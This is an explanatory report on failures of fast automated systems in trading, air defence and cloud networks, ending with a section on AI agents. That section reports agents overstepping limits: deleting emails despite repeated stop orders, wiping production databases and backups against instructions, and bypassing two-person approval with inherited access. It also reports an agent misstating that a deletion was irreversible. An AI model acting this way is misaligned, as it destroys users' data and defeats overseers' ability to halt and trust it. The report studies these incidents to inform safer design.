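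The stocks switched at different times, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not, on the same days. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the switch with that of the whole market's rise that spring. In the most active fifth of the 1,082 stocks sampled, electronic messages rose by about 50 percent, a sign that trading programs were responding to the faster prices.

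For the largest fifth of stocks, the average gap between the price an investor paid and the midpoint of the spread fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An investor buying $10,000 of shares therefore saved about 17 cents, roughly 5 percent of this cost. The advertised spread narrowed more. Hendershott and his co-authors found no reliable effect in the smallest stocks, but most of those switched on the last day, which left little to compare.

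The saving came from market makers losing less often to traders who exploited their outdated offers. After the switch, more of the movement in prices happened without a trade, probably because programs updated their offers before anyone could exploit them. Investors did not get the whole benefit, because the firms supplying liquidity also earned more per trade. This surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to reduce those earnings. They suggest that the few firms with good programs had little competition at first. These figures come from a 2008 draft, but the abstract of the 2011 published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), reports the same main conclusions.

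Fast traders also help prices reach their new level after news. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days.

### Do fast traders stay when prices move sharply?

In a chapter of Sokolov (2017), *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, Konstantin Sokolov, Jonathan Brogaard and four others examined what high-frequency traders do when a price suddenly jumps or falls. Their Nasdaq trading records from 2008 and 2009 showed whether one of 26 high-frequency firms was the buyer or seller in each trade. They divided the day into ten-second intervals and picked out the most extreme 0.1% of price changes.

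On average, the high-frequency traders traded against these moves, buying when others rushed to sell and selling when others rushed to buy. They did so even when the price change turned out to be permanent, so they weren't just waiting to profit from a rebound. But when several stocks moved sharply at the same time, the fast firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Sokolov and his co-authors think the firms' holdings grew risky enough to trigger their internal limits.

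One ten-second interval in a thousand is about two per stock per day, so most of these "extreme" moves were far milder than the crash of 6 May 2010. The finding is reassuring about an ordinary bad moment in one stock, but not about a day when the whole market falls. The data covered only Nasdaq, which had 30 to 40 percent of trading in these stocks, so the same firms could have been taking liquidity elsewhere.

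Other evidence is less favourable and suggests that fast trading helps least when markets are under stress, which is when investors most need it. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, studied crashes lasting about a second and a half in 74 Nasdaq stocks. They called the fast traders' behaviour "ambiguous" and found that, on one measure, it made the price moves worse. In Tokyo, Moriyasu, Wee and Yu found that automated trading narrows spreads much less after extreme conditions, particularly large market declines.

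### Why the first order takes everything

Even when everyone trades by computer, a firm can profit by being slightly faster than the others. Suppose six equally fast firms see the good news about the $20.02 share at the same instant. One of them, the market maker, sends a message to cancel his offer, and the other five send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages for each stock one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first message decides the outcome. The market maker's cancellation arrives first only one time in six. In the other five cases he loses eight cents a share to the first buyer, and the other four buyers get nothing.

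Everyone in this race had the same public information, so the winner profited only by reacting sooner. Economists call this profit latency arbitrage. The market maker has to recover his losses through a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay. If one firm buys a faster connection, it wins every race until the others buy one too. By then all six have spent the money, and none is faster than the others.

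High-speed traders spend money on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and space near the exchanges' computers. Other investors hardly benefit when prices change ten microseconds (millionths of a second) sooner as a result.

### An auction every tenth of a second

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price. Arriving early in the interval gives an order no advantage.

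This changes the race in two ways. First, a firm that is ten microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news comes so near the end of an interval that the firm makes the auction and they miss it. With an auction every tenth of a second, that happens about one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, the market maker can cancel his offer before the auction. Second, if he is too slow, the buyers have to outbid one another for his shares, which pushes the price towards $20.10 and reduces his loss.

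In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batching allows for the limits of real ones. They predicted that more orders would be waiting in a batched market, which would make very short crashes less likely. The same probably wouldn't be true of longer crashes. The fund that sold futures on 6 May 2010 took about 20 minutes, long enough for 12,000 such auctions, and its program could have sold some contracts in each of them.

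Auctions also face practical objections. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If only one of them held auctions, investors who wanted to trade immediately might go elsewhere. If all of them held auctions but at different times, the arbitrage that links them would become harder. Some exchanges have proposed another option, a shorter fixed delay on incoming orders known as a speed bump.

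### How much the races cost

Opinions about these races used to range from the writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is "rigged" to a trading lobbyist's claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a "myth". Ordinary market data couldn't settle the matter because they omit orders that arrive too late to trade and cancellations that arrive too late to work, since neither affects the market.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the missing messages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority required the London Stock Exchange to provide all of the about 2.2 billion messages it had received and sent over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers looked for races, moments when several traders went after the same offer at almost the same time and some failed. The table gives their main results for the 100 largest British companies, except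 for the last two rows, which describe races in general.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Share of trading volume in races | about 22% |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Share of races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

Pressing a button takes a person at least 25,000 times as long as the winning margin. The margins were so small that in about 4 percent of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but moved ahead because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

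Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that the races cost other traders about 0.53 basis points of what they trade. That is 53 pence for a household that buys £10,000 of shares and £53,000 for a pension fund that trades £1 billion. The total was about £60 million a year in Britain. If the pattern in London holds everywhere, the estimated total for share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

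They also calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 percent. That would require market makers to pass on the whole saving, but the firms in New York kept part of theirs in 2003. The estimate also leaves out any costs of the new design. Budish helped invent batch auctions, so he has a stake in the result, although the method is open enough that others could repeat it with another exchange's messages.

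The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain or snow can disrupt the signal. In another chapter of Sokolov's thesis, he and Andriy Shkilko found that when bad weather removed these firms' advantage, trading became cheaper and prices less volatile. Trading also became cheaper after a change in one microwave company's business model narrowed the gap between fast and slow traders.

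This evidence is compatible with the benefits that Hendershott and his co-authors found. In 2003, software replaced clerks who could barely type fast enough, and market makers everywhere could react to news sooner. In the later races, firms compete to be microseconds ahead of rivals that are already extremely fast. According to research that Aquilina and his co-authors cite, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Extra speed seems to have been very valuable at first but much less so later, at least to anyone outside the races.

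### A simple model of the best delay

If the last few milliseconds of speed are worth little, a firm could use them to check its orders. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how long it should check.

Suppose a system runs an automatic check of length d, in milliseconds, before each action. Waiting costs c per millisecond. An action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action that gets through costs L. A longer check catches more errors, and the share it misses is e^(−d/s), where s measures how slowly the check works. If s is 10 milliseconds, the check misses 37 percent of errors after 10 milliseconds and 1 percent after 46. The expected cost of one action is

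cost = c × d + p × L × e^(−d/s)

Another millisecond of checking always costs c, but it prevents less and less loss as the check goes on. The firm should stop when the two are equal, which gives

best delay = s × ln(pL / (sc))

This applies when pL is greater than sc. Otherwise even the first millisecond costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

Let s be 10 milliseconds, c one cent, p one in a million and L $10 million. An unchecked action then has an expected loss of $10, and the best delay is about 46 milliseconds. If harm to other people raises the total loss to $100 million, the best delay rises to about 69 milliseconds.

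| Length of check | Expected cost per action if an error costs $10 million | Expected cost per action if an error costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| 10 milliseconds | $3.78 | $36.89 |
| 46 milliseconds | $0.56 | $1.47 |
| 69 milliseconds | $0.70 | $0.79 |
| 200 milliseconds | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Checking for too long usually costs less than checking too little. In the middle column, a check 23 milliseconds longer than the best one adds 14 cents to the cost of an action, while one 23 milliseconds shorter adds about 67 cents. Since nobody knows p or L exactly for a rare disaster, a firm that is unsure how long to check should lean towards the longer check.

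The same formula shows why firms rarely ask a person to approve each action. If a human reviewer's s is 10 seconds and waiting still costs a cent per millisecond, then sc is $100, far more than the $10 expected loss, so the firm does best with no human review. Review can be worthwhile when waiting is cheap. The Citigroup trader's order was meant to sell over a whole day, so a minute's pause for a colleague to check it would have cost almost nothing.

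The model assumes that a long enough check would catch every error, which is too optimistic. If half of all errors are of a kind nobody wrote a check for, as with Ariane 5, the best delay falls by only 7 milliseconds, to about 39. The firm then still has an expected loss of about $5 per action, however long it waits. To reduce that loss, it has to make each error less harmful, for example by limiting order size.

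### Why firms check too little

A firm normally chooses the delay that minimizes its own expected cost. If an error costs the firm $10 million and everyone else $90 million, the firm will check for 46 milliseconds when 69 would be best overall. In the table's last column, the shorter check raises the total expected cost per action from $0.79 to $1.47, and others bear the whole increase. If the firm bore only a thousandth of the $100 million, it would not check at all.

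Fines like Citigroup's can correct this by making the firm pay for harm to others. But the less likely a firm thinks regulators are to discover an error and punish the firm for it, the less a fine will affect how long the firm spends checking.

In a race, the cost of waiting no longer rises gradually, because even a slight delay can lose the whole prize. Suppose six equally fast firms compete for $3, close to the average value of a race in London. Each firm wins one race in six and earns an average of 50 cents per attempt. If errors cost it 10 cents per attempt, it keeps 40 cents. A 23-millisecond check would catch nine-tenths of its errors. But if only one firm added a check, even one lasting a tenth of a millisecond, it would lose every race and earn nothing.

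If all six firms ran the same check and the prize stayed the same, each would still win one race in six and would keep 49 cents instead of 40. But a firm that ran the check alone would lose races to its faster rivals, so none has a reason to start. The same problem could arise between armies that fear firing second. In a market, an exchange can solve part of it by setting the pace for everyone, for example by holding an auction every tenth of a second. A firm could then run the 23-millisecond check and still reach the same auction as its rivals about three times in four. But an exchange that sells fast connections and data has a reason to keep the race going.

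## Do weapons and computer networks fail in the same way?

An air-defence crew also has to choose whether to act or check first, and it may die if it checks for too long. Armies therefore rely heavily on software to identify incoming aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen.

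### How a Patriot battery picks a target

A battery's radar detects an object and tracks its position, speed and height. Software compares the track with stored descriptions of known threats. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, called IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The computer uses the flight path and the answer to assign the object to a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and shows the crew the matching symbol.

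The software also predicts where a ballistic missile will land. American forces let six Iraqi missiles fall in 2003 because of where they were predicted to land, a military spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In semi-automatic mode an operator gives the command to fire, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF signal is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because it may be a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, or the battery may lack the right codes.

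### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

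The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as soon as it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.

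The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had covered false alarms only briefly. A person was in the loop but had little to go on except the symbol and the missing answer. A data link to headquarters would have helped more than extra time.

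The two countries' accounts differ in emphasis. The American military attributed the mistake to the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. The British list is more useful to a designer, since some aircraft in any large air force will have broken equipment.

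### The second aircraft, and the arithmetic of false alarms

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, but the published summary didn't explain the misidentification, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). If both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, their agreement was only weak evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

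The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, and Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 missions. But because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at, those two aircraft made up nearly one in five of the Patriots' 11 targets.

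This is the same problem of rare errors and frequent false alarms that arises with warning lights. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.4 percent of the targets. The Board made a similar point about the operating procedure, which was largely automatic. Such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

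The Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future wars to be harder. Patriots would have to fight missiles and aircraft at once, which would leave operators less time to use that control. People also did not always do better on their own. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### The argument for a "flash war"

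Each Patriot shootdown went no further than one wrong decision, because the friendly aircraft didn't fire back. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about automated forces that return fire. In *Army of None* (2018), he calls the possible result a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010.

He argues that if the side that reacts faster wins, each side has a reason to hand decisions to machines, even if both would rather keep people involved. Each also keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how the two systems will respond to each other. In his scenario, one system makes an error during a crisis, perhaps by treating a harmless manoeuvre as an attack and firing. The other side's system correctly detects an attack and fires back. The battle may then spread before either government knows it has begun. In a market, the exchange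 can halt trading for everyone at once, but no outside authority can halt both sides in a war.

Suppose each system answers an attack with 1.5 times as many shots as it received. A single mistaken shot leads to a reply of about 58 shots after ten rounds and 3,300 after twenty. If each reply takes ten seconds, twenty rounds last less than three and a half minutes. If people decide on each reply and take six hours, the same twenty rounds last five days, and diplomats have time to intervene. But if each system answers with 0.8 times as many shots as it received, the exchange ends after a total of about five shots, however fast the replies are.

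Whether the exchange grows therefore depends on how strongly each side replies. Speed matters because it leaves no time for anyone to order a weaker reply or none. The argument is most convincing for weapons ordered to retaliate, and much less so for purely defensive ones. Two Patriot batteries on opposite sides of a border could face each other for years without firing, because neither sends anything towards the other.

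### The false alarm of 1983

Scharre opens his book with a man who refused to pass on a machine's error. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

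A program would have reported whatever its rules required. Scharre argues that Petrov understood what a false report would mean and could ask whether the attack made sense. But some of his reasoning would be easy to automate. A rule could have withheld a full alert until radar confirmed the launch, though this would have delayed the alert by several minutes if the attack had been real.

The case is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have noticed too that radar showed no missiles, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even, and another officer with the same doubts might have passed it on.

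Three and a half weeks earlier, Soviet air defence personnel had made a fatal error with little automation involved. For about two hours they tracked, on and off, a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and then a fighter pilot shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

When an exchange halts trading, everyone on it stops together, so nobody loses by stopping. A general can halt only his own weapons. If the enemy keeps firing, he loses soldiers by halting, so two sides that both want to stop may each wait for the other. A hotline between governments can help them stop together, though a call takes minutes.

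Damage from weapons is also harder to reverse than damage in financial markets. Share prices recovered on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because the companies were worth about as much as they had been that morning, and an exchange can cancel a few trades. Deaths in battle are permanent and give both governments a new reason to fight. An enemy may also feed false data into a system, knowing that it will react before anyone checks the data.

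These differences make a flash war more dangerous than a flash crash, but other differences make it less likely. A trading program can send another order within a millisecond, while a missile may take minutes to arrive and a ship may take days. Military forces also run out of ammunition. Governments can keep some decisions, especially those about nuclear weapons, away from fast systems, whereas a firm that trades by hand cannot compete with high-frequency traders.

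Keeping people in charge has its own dangers. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down such missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. The following year, also in the Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

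The *Stark* needed a faster defence, and the *Vincennes* needed a crew that read its instruments correctly. More automation might have helped in both cases, but greater automation, and greater trust in it, destroyed the Tornado. How much to automate depends partly on how many real attacks and how many harmless aircraft a crew should expect, and those numbers can change within a day.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, used to explore these problems. Players acted for opposing governments in a future conflict in East Asia, where autonomous weapons were common, and could choose how much the weapons did without human approval. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Some players had also given their weapons more autonomy to show resolve, which reduced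 human control as the crisis grew.

A game like this can show how such an escalation might happen, but not how likely it is or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower weapons. No flash war has happened so far, so the argument rests on analogies, imagined cases and games.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may mean deciding to switch a weapon on in a certain area rather than deciding on each target. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further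 human action. Other countries use other definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one.

Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people on board against fast or massed attacks, where waiting for approval would make the defense ineffective. It also limits how long an error can continue by requiring a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must also follow the law of war and take appropriate care.

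On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, so a new text may have replaced the 2023 wording. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in July that the update should tighten the definitions. It noted that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander under pressure could change doctrine and policy faster than hardware.

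Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. According to a revised targeting guide approved in April 2026, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" (Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the guide concerns future warfare and the official was describing current practice. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo two months later set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

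### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

A mistake in a computer network doesn't draw return fire, but it can spread to millions of machines within minutes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that watches computers for attacks. On Windows, part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious software early but where a crash takes down the whole computer.

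The company releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files of rules that describe new kinds of attack. In July 2024, the company did not release these files in stages, because the rules had to arrive quickly to protect customers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule, introduced that February, that could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every such rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place, so the program never tried to read the missing item. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there. The program tried to read it, went past the end of the 20-item list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

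CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule repeatedly, but all 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place. Another program checked each new rule before release. It was built on the assumption that the computer would supply 21 items, so it approved the faulty rule. As with Ariane 5, the tests contained the same wrong assumption as the product. Four earlier releases had worked, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives this record as one reason the company was confident in releasing the new rules.

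CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. That is an average of about 1,800 machines a second over the 78 minutes. The effects were out of proportion to that percentage because many of the machines ran critical services, such as those of airlines.

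### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

CrowdStrike's file contained a plain mistake, but the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, came from two copies of a program that each followed its normal procedure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other services use. Programs look up its addresses in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS changes these addresses constantly as it adds machines or removes broken ones, so it automated the work. One program, the Planner, writes lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the plans in DNS. The copies work independently in separate locations so the system can survive the loss of one.

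Late on 19 October, one Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the installed one. While unusually long delays held it up, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly installed one of them. When the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region, it replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date. The second Enactor had just begun its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the plan that the first had installed, which removed every address for the database.

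At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, so no Enactor could install a new plan, and people had to repair the records by hand. The extra copies of the Enactor, which protected the system against a broken machine, had made this conflict possible. A second check just before each change, or a rule against deleting a plan in use, should have prevented it.

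Engineers identified the address records as the cause at 12:38 a.m. and had restored them by 2:25 a.m. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later.

### Why removing the fault did not end the damage

CrowdStrike's corrected file could reach a computer only if the computer stayed online long enough to download it. Many kept crashing before they could, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. Somebody then had to start each of these machines in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the bad file, according to GeekWire. Unless an organisation could automate this, its staff had to fix the computers one by one, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours,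 or a year's work for more than 1,000 people.

Withdrawing the file sooner would have reduced the number of broken computers, but not the work needed to repair each one. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the company's Windows installations were online by the end of 24 July, and about 99 percent by the end of 29 July. These shares include machines that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was for affected customers.

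AWS could repair its own machines centrally, but feedback loops slowed the recovery. Another AWS program keeps a short-term record, called a lease, for every physical server on which customers can start new virtual machines. The leases depend on DynamoDB, and they expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals expired before it could finish them, which added more renewals to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit new requests and restart the program's machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

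Customers could now start virtual machines, but a backlog of network settings left many of the machines without a connection. Automatic health checks tested some of them before the settings arrived, recorded a failure, and took healthy equipment out of service. The next check often succeeded and put it back. Repeatedly removing and restoring equipment overloaded the checking system, which then removed even more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, and the connection errors stopped. Automatic removal is a sensible safeguard when a few machines break, but here it was triggered by the delay in network settings.

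| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until engineers removed the original fault | 78 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Time until recovery | nearly 11 days, for about 99% of Windows installations | 14 hours 32 minutes, and longer for some customers |
| Main obstacle after the fault was gone | crashed computers could not download the fix | expired records, backlogs and misleading health checks |

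About 82 percent of the AWS event's duration came after the address records were repaired. AWS and CrowdStrike each wrote the account of their own outage, so they included little about customers' losses, but they were unusually frank about the technical errors. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and said it would limit how much capacity a failed health check could remove. CrowdStrike began sending out its rule files in stages.

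### Markets, weapons and networks compared

The first error looks similar in all three fields. The Patriot battery used a stored description that was too broad, CrowdStrike had a number that was off by one, AWS relied on an out-of-date check, and an old flag at Knight activated the wrong code. The larger differences are in what people can do afterwards. A company that owns its whole network can shut it down and accept the disruption, but an army that shuts down its defences during an attack may not get the chance to restart them.

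| | Markets | Weapons | Computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt the system? | An exchange can stop everyone who trades on it, though other exchanges may stay open | Each side can halt only its own weapons | The operator can halt its own service, but customers may have to repair their own machines |
| Can people undo its actions? | Sometimes, by cancelling trades or paying compensation | No | Usually, but repairs can take far longer than the fault lasted |
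| Is an adversary present? | Competitors always, manipulators sometimes | Yes, and it may supply false inputs on purpose | Attackers often, though neither of these outages involved one |
| How do errors spread? | Through prices, which trigger other firms' orders | Through shared software and, in a flash war, the enemy's replies | Through updates, services that depend on one another, and retries |

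## What changes when the fast system is an AI agent?

An AI agent chooses its own steps, unlike the programs at Knight, CrowdStrike and AWS, which followed steps that engineers had written in advance, even when those steps no longer made sense. The agent is built on an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, and uses tools to carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The model produces a plan, other software turns the plan into an action such as running a command or sending an e-mail, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again.

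Suppose the owner of the headphone shop replaces her pricing program with an agent and asks it to keep her prices competitive. When the misplaced decimal point turns a cost of $42.50 into $4.25, the agent might do better than the program did. Even without a rule for this case, it could compare the new cost with last month's invoices and ask the supplier about the difference. But it might instead record in its notes that the supplier has cut prices by 90 percent, then lower the shop's price to $5.10, buy advertising for the sale, and cancel an order with a second supplier who now looks expensive. The old program could only set the wrong price, so the owner could work out her loss from the number of sales. The agent's mistake about the supplier's prices would cause several kinds of damage, and correcting the shop's price would not bring back the cancelled order.

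An agent can also misread the request. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen instead, charging about $31 to his card. Another agent, based on Anthropic's model Claude, ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock, it bought a live fish, and the business went broke. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the business failed slowly enough that somebody had plenty of time to step in.

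### The inbox that kept emptying

A director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was watching when an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw began to delete e-mails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She told it to stop several times, but it kept deleting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 e-mails by the time she got to her computer and shut down the process.

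She detected the error almost at once and didn't need to diagnose it before trying to stop the agent. She spent nearly all of the exposure time finding a stop that worked. At Knight, by contrast, staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. A message telling an agent to stop is another input for the model to process, while ending the program doesn't depend on how the model responds.

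Instructions given in advance can fail in the same way. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a ban in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. Knight's $2 million limit on unwanted positions had a similar weakness, because no software enforced it.

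During a routine task on a test system at a company called PocketOS, a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted the production database and every backup of the storage volume in about nine seconds. It used a digital key that had been issued for managing web addresses but also allowed its holder to delete live data. A careless engineer or an ordinary script with the same key could have done equal damage. But a script deletes a database only if somebody has written that step, so a reviewer could catch it before the script runs.

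Some accidents are harder to see than an emptying inbox. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the likely source of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### What people could restore

Jason Lemkin, the founder whose database Replit's agent deleted, got his data back. He later wrote that a rollback had worked, although the agent had told him the deletion was irreversible. Anyone cleaning up after an agent should therefore check its account of the damage.

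Other people were less lucky. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity wanted to clear one project's temporary files, but the agent deleted an entire section of the drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed. At PocketOS, the agent had deleted the backups along with the database. Waghmare and Sufi's first condition for undoing an action exactly is a full record of the earlier state, which was missing in both cases.

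Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. A missing record was probably not the problem here. The stranger had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

An agent can also inherit a person's authority. In December 2025, an engineer at AWS assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug. Kiro had the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval AWS normally required for changes to live systems. That rule depends on the engineer being the only one who uses that access. Kiro deleted and recreated the whole environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. AWS tightened its review requirements afterwards.

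### What the incident counts mean

These accidents come from a collection of 695 that Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew from the 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, entries the repositories had tagged as agentic, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against news reports and other sources, and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people around it.

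They sorted the rest into 12 types of failure and two levels of autonomy. Autonomy was low if the user took part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and high if the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. The table shows three of the types, and an incident can appear under more than one.

| What went wrong | High autonomy | Low autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
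| Somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 38 | 114 | 152 |
| Somebody tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, but failed | 17 | 25 | 42 |
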